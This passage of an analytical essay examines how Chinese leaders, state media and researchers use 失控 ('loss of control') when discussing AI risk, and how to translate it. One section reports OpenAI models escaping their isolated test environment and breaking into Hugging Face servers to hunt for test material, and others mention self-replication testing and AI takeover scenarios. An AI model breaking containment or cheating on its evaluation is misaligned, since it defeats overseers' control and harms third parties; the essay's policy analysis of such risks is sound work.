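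There are other signs that Xi's concern had grown. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed out that Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of their remarks on AI, or in a brief catch-all phrase. In July Xi gave it a prominent place, and he had discussed it at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described the tone of his 8 July speech to scientists as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". If this description is right, Xi had become more worried about AI, but mainly about problems that already exist rather than a future takeover.

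The July speech is strong evidence that the leadership wanted to be seen taking AI's risks more seriously, and moderate evidence that those risks include systems behaving in ways their makers did not intend. It is weak evidence that Xi fears for humanity's survival.

### How Xinhua explained it

Two days after the speech, four reporters at Xinhua, the state news agency, discussed Xi's second point in a commentary, *Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Controllability* (2026). They begin their account of the dangers with a dramatic warning that a country that ignores the risks will face 巨大隐患, "huge hidden dangers", once machines start to "think autonomously" and algorithms take a large part in public decisions. They then name three dangers: algorithmic bias may widen the digital divide, "information cocoons" (信息茧房, the Chinese term for information bubbles) may limit people to a narrow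 range of views, and data misuse may invade privacy and threaten security.

The section on keeping AI "always under human control" is just as focused on administration. The reporters cite the revised Cybersecurity Law (which now covers AI), special rules for deepfakes and generative AI, and standards that set ethical limits. They quote Xi's sentence on 失控 as part of a method for balancing development with security, and assure readers that trustworthy AI does not mean putting AI in shackles.

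The reporters use a harsher phrase when they write that China wants to stop AI technology from 失控反噬人类福祉, "going out of control and turning on human welfare". The verb 反噬 literally means "to bite back", as an animal might bite its keeper, so it suits a machine that turns against people, and the potential victim is humanity as a whole. But the harm described is to 福祉, "welfare" or "well-being", which biased algorithms and stolen data can also damage. When TC260 wanted to refer to survival, it used a much graver expression, 人类生存发展 ("human survival and development").

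The commentary is good evidence that Chinese officials could comfortably read Xi's words in the ordinary sense, because a state agency explained them that way to the public and attributed no larger fear to him. It is much weaker evidence of what Xi himself meant. The reporters may have chosen examples that readers would recognise, and the agency was also promoting AI, so it had little reason to frighten readers.

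### "Groundbreaking" or out of scope

Foreign specialists who followed the conference disagreed about how much had changed. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contains separate assessments published for the Asia Society. Paul Triolo called Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking". He explained that in China 安全 had more often meant public safety and social stability, and that the conference suggested growing attention to loss of control. He also reported that a leading AI safety researcher had joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

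By contrast, Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described safety as a matter of security and control over information. Graylin concluded that the authorities still cared mainly about whether AI-generated content followed state rules, and that proposals about AI escaping human control were unlikely to win support in Beijing. He thought cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects.

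Both accounts can be right. Triolo was mostly describing China's safety researchers and the signal Xi had sent them, while Graylin was describing the daily work of regulators and companies, which a new phrase in a leader's speech could take months to affect. But Graylin's evidence counts against any claim that Xi's sentence expressed a fear already common among the officials who regulate AI.

In the Asia Society collection, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, thought the distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" overlapped with Western concerns about misaligned AI and misuse. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, was more cautious in DigiChina's forum. She thought the phrase might reflect concern about flaws in model design, but found it unclear whether China's leaders worried about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. She thought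 失控 most probably referred to AI systems that misbehave.

Xi's phrase alone is weak evidence that he feared catastrophe. TC260 classifies a model's technical defects as inherent risks and AI's escape from human control as a derivative (衍生) risk, so the phrase is broad enough to include the catastrophic case but does not single it out. Xinhua's reporters illustrated the phrase with technological ethics, data security and regulatory systems.

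Readers would have needed to treat even an explicit warning in this setting with some caution. Lu argued that as Chinese models catch up with American ones, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share international concerns. Xi may be sincere, but this gives him a motive to use the vocabulary of AI safety whether or not he personally expects a disaster.

### The wild horse and the stop button

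MIRI's memo already contained another apparent warning before Xi's speech. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". The Chinese expression is almost certainly 脱缰的野马 (tuōjiāng de yěmǎ), "a wild horse that has slipped its reins", which Chinese writers apply to rising prices, unruly children and anything else left unrestrained. A foreign reader may picture an animal with a will of its own, but a Chinese listener need not think of a horse at all, just as an English speaker doesn't when hearing about "runaway inflation".

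Xi also compared AI to a horse in the passage on China's own policies. He called it a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand li in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Both metaphors suggest a useful animal that needs a competent rider. Zhang's metaphor shows that he wanted governments to regulate AI, but by itself it isn't evidence for any stronger claim, such as that he feared a catastrophe.

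The same caution applies to the term "gray rhino". At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition between countries over AI would produce one. MIRI correctly explains the term as an obvious and severe threat that people ignore. But Chinese officials had been using it for years about local debt and the property market. Ding's use of it shows that he thought the danger was serious and neglected, but not what kind of danger he meant.

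In the same speech, Zhang went further than either metaphor. In the English text that MIRI quotes, he asked the international community to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that machines do not kill autonomously. He wanted AI tested throughout its life cycle, so that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".

Here the four questions have better answers: AI might go out of control, humanity should control it, people may die, and control depends on whether anyone can still stop the machine. An emergency stop is ordinary equipment on an escalator or a lathe, where an operator presses it. Zhang put humanity in the operator's place and treated the ability to use the stop as something the world could lose. His concern is close to what AI researchers call loss of control.

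Zhang may have been thinking chiefly of weapons, since the Security Council was discussing peace and security and he mentioned autonomous killing immediately before the stop button. A drone swarm that ignored a cease-fire order would fit everything he said, but it would eventually run out of power. "Beyond human control" is also a translation, and the original could be any of several Chinese phrases. The passage is fairly strong evidence that a senior Chinese diplomat publicly raised the possibility of AI that people cannot stop, but weak evidence that he expected such AI to threaten human survival.

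A speaker who means extinction can say so. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also briefed the Security Council that July and said there was a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind".

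## When fear of catastrophe is read as ordinary-risk language

On 16 November 2026 the Party journal *Qiushi* printed an essay in which Qing Yuan warned that AI might threaten human survival. The essay does not contain the word 失控, so a researcher who tracks Chinese concern about AI by searching for that word would miss it.

Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) gives the warning in a single sentence, which begins 更令人警惕的是 ("more alarming still"). It warns that frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, 已有脱离人类约束的迹象 ("already show signs of breaking away from human constraints"). It also warns that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI may develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and major safety risks that threaten human survival may even appear.

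Searching for related words would not help much. The character 控 occurs seven times in the essay. Five are in 管控, as in the control of deepfakes or military AI. One is in 可控, in a heading from Xi Jinping's July speech, and one is in 控制, in Xi's phrase "always under human control". A reader who looked only at these would take the essay for a routine piece on regulation.

The four questions work better than a search. In this sentence, frontier models are slipping out of control, humans should hold control, and the possible harm is to the survival of the species. Qing Yuan does not discuss whether anyone could regain control, but the other three answers are enough to show that the sentence uses "out of control" in the catastrophic sense.

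Qing Yuan hedges more as the danger grows, and mentions catastrophe only in the second half of the sentence. The signs exist "already", the divergent goals "may" develop, and the threat to survival "may even appear" (甚至可能出现), a phrase TC260 had used two months earlier about AI breaking away from human control. 约束 ("constraint") is a looser word than 控制 ("control"), and elsewhere in the essay Qing Yuan uses 约束 three times for limits on autonomous weapons. The first claim is therefore fairly modest, since a model that breaks the rules of a test may have broken away from human constraints even if its developer can still switch it off.

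The meaning of 智能爆发 is also in some doubt. In AI research, an intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". But Chinese developers do discuss the process itself. According to the post, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The looser translation affects only how AI becomes dangerous, because the clauses that follow describe the divergent goals and the threat to survival.

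### Survival at the end of a list

The warning about survival comes right after a list of much more familiar dangers in the same paragraph. Qing Yuan writes that in 2026 people in several places faked recordings of politicians and altered historical footage, and that criminals used open-source tools to mass-produce false content, which quickly stirred up public opinion in several countries (搅动多国舆情). Qing Yuan also writes that criminals used AI to attack the water and power systems of several cities, and that in war an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict.

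The phrase "more alarming still" places survival above every danger listed before it, so a sceptic would be wrong to read it as one more item in an official's list of troubles, next to the runaway opinion that county governments worry about. Qing Yuan explains that these dangers belong together because they cross borders, they spread fast, and no country can handle them alone. The paragraph is about how risks spread (传导) and pile up (叠加), the verbs that Xi used in 2016 for risks that grow into political ones. Putting the dangers in one paragraph is evidence that Qing Yuan wants international governance, but it doesn't show that Qing Yuan thinks a faked recording and a threat to the species are similar in scale.

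The remedies are mild for a danger of this size. Qing Yuan wants countries to share tools for detecting risks, leave room for trials, and begin cooperating on subjects of "low sensitivity", such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. The essay doesn't propose banning or pausing anything. This could mean that Qing Yuan doesn't take the gravest danger very seriously, but the essay offers another explanation, that the major powers trust each other too little to agree on anything harder.

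jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) in so authoritative an outlet. The assessment depends on the outlet as much as the language. TC260 had mentioned threats to human survival in 2025, and the scientist Zeng Yi had spoken of extinction at the United Nations two years before that, but neither had *Qiushi*'s standing within the Party. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay for the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

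The byline, "Qing Yuan," gives no post or institution, so it does not show how much institutional backing the essay has. The name may be a pen name. Party publications often use one for a group of writers, and if that is the case here, the essay would have more backing than a scholar's article. The safest conclusion is that the journal's editors considered the warning acceptable for officials to read and repeat.

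### One word for a break-in and a takeover

Four months earlier, *Qiushi*'s website had published *Who Will Take the Blame for AI Possibly Going Out of Control?* by Zhong Yan (2026), who began by announcing that something humanity had long feared had finally happened. The commentary contains 失控 seven times, counting the headline.

The event was a mid-July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. The company had been testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, researchers had relaxed the safety restrictions but had not allowed direct internet access. The models broke out of their isolated environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and found a way into its servers. Zhong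 Yan compares them to a student who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

Zhong Yan calls this incident 失控. It would probably be a Deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, since OpenAI identified its models within days. In the same commentary, Zhong Yan also uses 失控 for the outcome that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers 10 to 20% likely, but adds an adverb there and writes 完全失控, "completely out of control".

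The two uses of 失控 are connected. Zhong Yan retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that uses up the Earth because its only goal is to make paper clips. Zhong Yan concludes that hundreds or thousands of small steps can lead an AI system to a result its designers never imagined, even if each answer it gives looks safe. On this view, the break-in was a small example of the mechanism that could one day cause a catastrophe. A reader who gave 失控 a single meaning throughout would misunderstand either the incident or Hinton's estimate.

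The commentary also has an obvious political purpose. Zhong Yan criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that innovation suffers, and the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying little attention to safety. Zhong Yan writes that the American approach is very likely to make AI 脱轨 ("go off the rails"), and gives "this AI loss of control" as an example. Zhong Yan applies "loss of control" to an American company's software, although Chinese commentators called the term a smear in 2021 when foreigners applied it to a Chinese rocket.

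The blame gives Zhong Yan a reason to make the incident sound serious, so the commentary's tone is weak evidence of fear and better evidence of how Party writers are willing to use 失控. A search for the term would return this commentary but not Qing Yuan's weightier essay.

### Is it really about Party control?

Some foreign analysts think that Chinese officials who talk about safe AI mostly mean AI that does not threaten the Party. Alex Colville made a well-documented case for this in a 2025 analysis for China Media Project, responding to a growing belief that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. Part of the evidence for convergence was an AI safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024.

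Colville compared the pledge with a national standard for generative AI that regulators released a few months later and that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard requires developers to guard against 31 risks. The first listed are violations of "core socialist values", which include content that undermines national unity or social stability. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. One set of sample questions, produced partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a potential threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

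Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the standards. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's named none and described the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's recommended some and praised government initiatives.

This evidence shows that 安全 can mean political security in the rules Chinese companies must follow. When a Chinese company reports that its chatbot has passed the required safety tests, much of the testing probably concerned political content, and passing is weak evidence about whether the model would resist being switched off.

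Colville's argument is less convincing about the pledge. A company that helps write rules on political content, because it must obey them to stay in business, can still test its models for dangerous abilities. The standard also covers what public chatbots produce, so its drafters had little reason to discuss machines that escape. Learning what Chinese writers fear from such machines requires reading the texts that discuss them. Colville does not deny that the danger exists, and says that scientists and policymakers on both sides are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

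The argument applies to another text only if the Party could plausibly be the one losing control. That reading clearly fits the standard, but it fits Qing Yuan's sentence badly, because the models in the OpenAI incident were American and the Party cannot lose control of systems it never controlled. "Goals that differ from human expectations" could perhaps politely describe a disloyal chatbot, but a disloyal chatbot does not threaten human survival. Qing Yuan may well care about the Party's survival too, since an event that killed everyone would end Communist rule, but the sentence still does not use "human" to mean "Party".

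The reading fits other recent texts much better. On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen named six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. The essay does not mention human extinction, according to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Chen's first concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability, and his second was cyberattacks. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Le Grand Continent, 2026), an introduction to the essay's French translation, concludes that the Party worries mainly about its hold on the political process.

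That is a fair reading of Chen. But Chen runs an intelligence service, whose job is to look for threats to the regime in any new technology. The French headline generalises too far when it turns his concerns into "Xi's great fear", as does Thorbecke's column when it treats them as Beijing's nightmare. TC260 had warned of threats to human survival a year earlier, and *Qiushi* did so two months later. The minister, the committee and the journal have different roles, so a reader who takes one of them as China's view could reach very different conclusions depending on which they choose.

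### What advisers rank and developers test

Evidence other than wording can help show how much weight a warning has in practice. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes two small exercises, in early 2024 and early 2026. In each, about a dozen people who advise the Chinese government and companies on AI policy ranked risks such as job losses, bias and catastrophic risk by how much each worried them for the coming decade.

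In 2024 the participants ranked job losses sixth out of seven. In 2026 they ranked job losses second, just behind misinformation and far ahead of everything else. Sheehan does not give the rank of catastrophic risk in either year, but it was third at best in 2026.

Sheehan calls the exercises very unscientific, and the participants may not have revealed their real views. A ranking also measures relative concern, so someone who expects AI to take millions of jobs and sees a 5% chance that it kills everyone might still put jobs first. Both exercises took place before Xi's July speech and the OpenAI incident. Even so, the 2026 result counts against the idea that most Chinese policy advisers privately share Qing Yuan's gravest fear.

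It also fits an older habit of watching public anger. In 2024 there was an online outcry over robotaxis in Wuhan, when a taxi company accused technology firms of taking drivers' livelihoods. Several influential advisers told Sheehan that the outcry had made officials take job losses seriously. A recent headline in *Science and Technology Daily*, in Sheehan's translation, says that both AI and "technological anxiety" must be controllable, so the word applies to the public's mood as well as to the technology.

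*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) found that the rules Chinese AI companies work under mainly target harmful content and security problems, and do much less to prevent catastrophes. It also reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results.

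If the reports are right that DeepSeek tested for self-replication, the company must have some version of the escape scenario in mind, even if it never discusses this in public. Tests for ordinary risks, such as those of a delivery robot, don't check whether the machine can copy itself. Because DeepSeek's tests are unpublished, outsiders cannot judge them, and they are little evidence that the company could control what it found.

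Other Chinese institutions are more open about such dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework with two kinds of threshold for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. The framework is voluntary, and its publishers offered it as an example for other developers.

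Readers need to be as careful with "catastrophic" as with 失控. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, partly because the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Their definition of an AI catastrophe starts at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which a terrible factory explosion could reach. Their conclusion is plausible on that definition, but neither this list nor the Central Committee's similar one of July 2024 is much evidence that the authorities fear human extinction.

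jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese AI companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously, but not AI far beyond human ability. That might explain why firms with ambitious plans for self-training models publish so little about keeping them under control. It is only an impression, and firms also have commercial reasons to keep test results private.

### Warnings as diplomacy

Some of the most explicit Chinese warnings of catastrophic risk have come in international settings, where they also help China gain a place in discussions of global rules and argue for rules that suit it. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition.

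The best evidence for this objection concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders present as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and found that the association mainly represents China abroad and showed few signs of testing models at home. It launched in Paris, alongside the February 2025 AI summit. They think the government backed it mostly to take part in global discussions.

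The same researchers also concluded that the association's experts appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks. Some of its member institutes test models for both kinds of danger, including answers that might harm China's national image and advice on making dangerous chemicals, although the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. So the scientists may be sincere even if the state has a diplomatic motive for giving them a platform.

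Qing Yuan's essay fits the objection in several ways. It is about global governance, it complains about export controls by "certain countries", and it appeared three days before Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said the day after the meeting that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. But *Qiushi* is a Chinese-language journal that officials read for guidance, which makes it an odd place for a message meant only for Americans.

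Diplomacy also doesn't explain why Chinese state media sometimes publish warnings that go further than government policy. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi. The interview, published in February 2026, followed an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Beijing has since dismissed American calls to slow down, so Zeng was not simply repeating a negotiating position. This evidence is modest, because Zeng is a scientist and China Daily publishes largely for foreigners.

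The objection is about whether the speaker is sincere, not what the words mean. A diplomat who warns of extinction only to win influence is still talking about extinction, so even a reader who doubts the warning would be wrong to translate it as a remark about faulty products or unruly public opinion. Sincerity is more plausible when a warning goes against the speaker's interests, for example by delaying a national project or starting a dispute with a powerful ministry, but Qing Yuan's essay doesn't commit China to either.

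### "Loss of control" in Chinese

Chinese readers have the reverse problem when translators use 失控 for "loss of control" in English warnings. Both terms are vague, but English-speaking AI researchers tend to associate "loss of control" with disaster. A Chinese official who knows 失控 from reports on bad loans and icy roads may not make that connection.

Zhong Yan's commentary shows how much can depend on the translator. One paragraph summarises the views of Hinton, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, using a different Chinese expression for each.

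| Speaker | Chinese wording | Literal meaning | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 人工智能完全失控 | AI goes completely out of control | Who had control; what happens to people |
| Musk | 不再受人类控制，甚至对人类构成生存威胁 | No longer under human control, and even a threat to human survival | Whether humans could regain control |
| LeCun, on a view he rejects | 人工智能将接管世界 | AI will take over the world | What happens to people |

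In English, Hinton has put the chance of AI taking control from humans at 10 to 20%, and at other times has given the same figure for human extinction. 完全失控 ("completely out of control") is milder than either, because it doesn't imply intent. It can describe a lorry skidding on ice, whereas a takeover requires an AI that acts against people. Zhong Yan's readers could infer the stronger meaning from the lines on Musk and LeCun, but someone who read only the sentence about Hinton might wonder why the estimate was alarming.

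News headlines usually avoid the problem by naming the harm. In September 2026 Global Times, citing the American outlet Axios, reported that three researchers at the AI company Anthropic feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. David Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates the Chinese headline as a "doomsday warning" that AI might destroy humanity if it "gets out of control". The Chinese phrase was very probably 失控. Readers are unlikely to take it for a remark about a faulty product, because the same headline mentions the destruction of humanity.

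Misunderstanding is more likely in technical lists, where "loss of control" may appear without explanation between bias and cyberattacks. If a translator writes 失控风险 ("loss-of-control risk"), a Chinese engineer could reasonably think of the single robot in TC260's clause on automated warehouses. Specialists who work in both languages can miss this because they already treat the terms as equivalent. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, describe a loss-of-control event as one in which an AI evades its creators, gathers resources, copies itself and amasses power. They then cite TC260's principle of "preventing loss of control" as recognition of that danger. The principle covers that danger, but it also covers misbehaving software agents.

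A translator can prevent most of this misreading with a few more characters. 人类失去对人工智能的控制 ("humans lose control of AI") names both the controller and the thing controlled. If the English source also means that control may be impossible to regain, the translator has to add 且难以恢复 ("and it is hard to restore"), because 失控 doesn't imply this.
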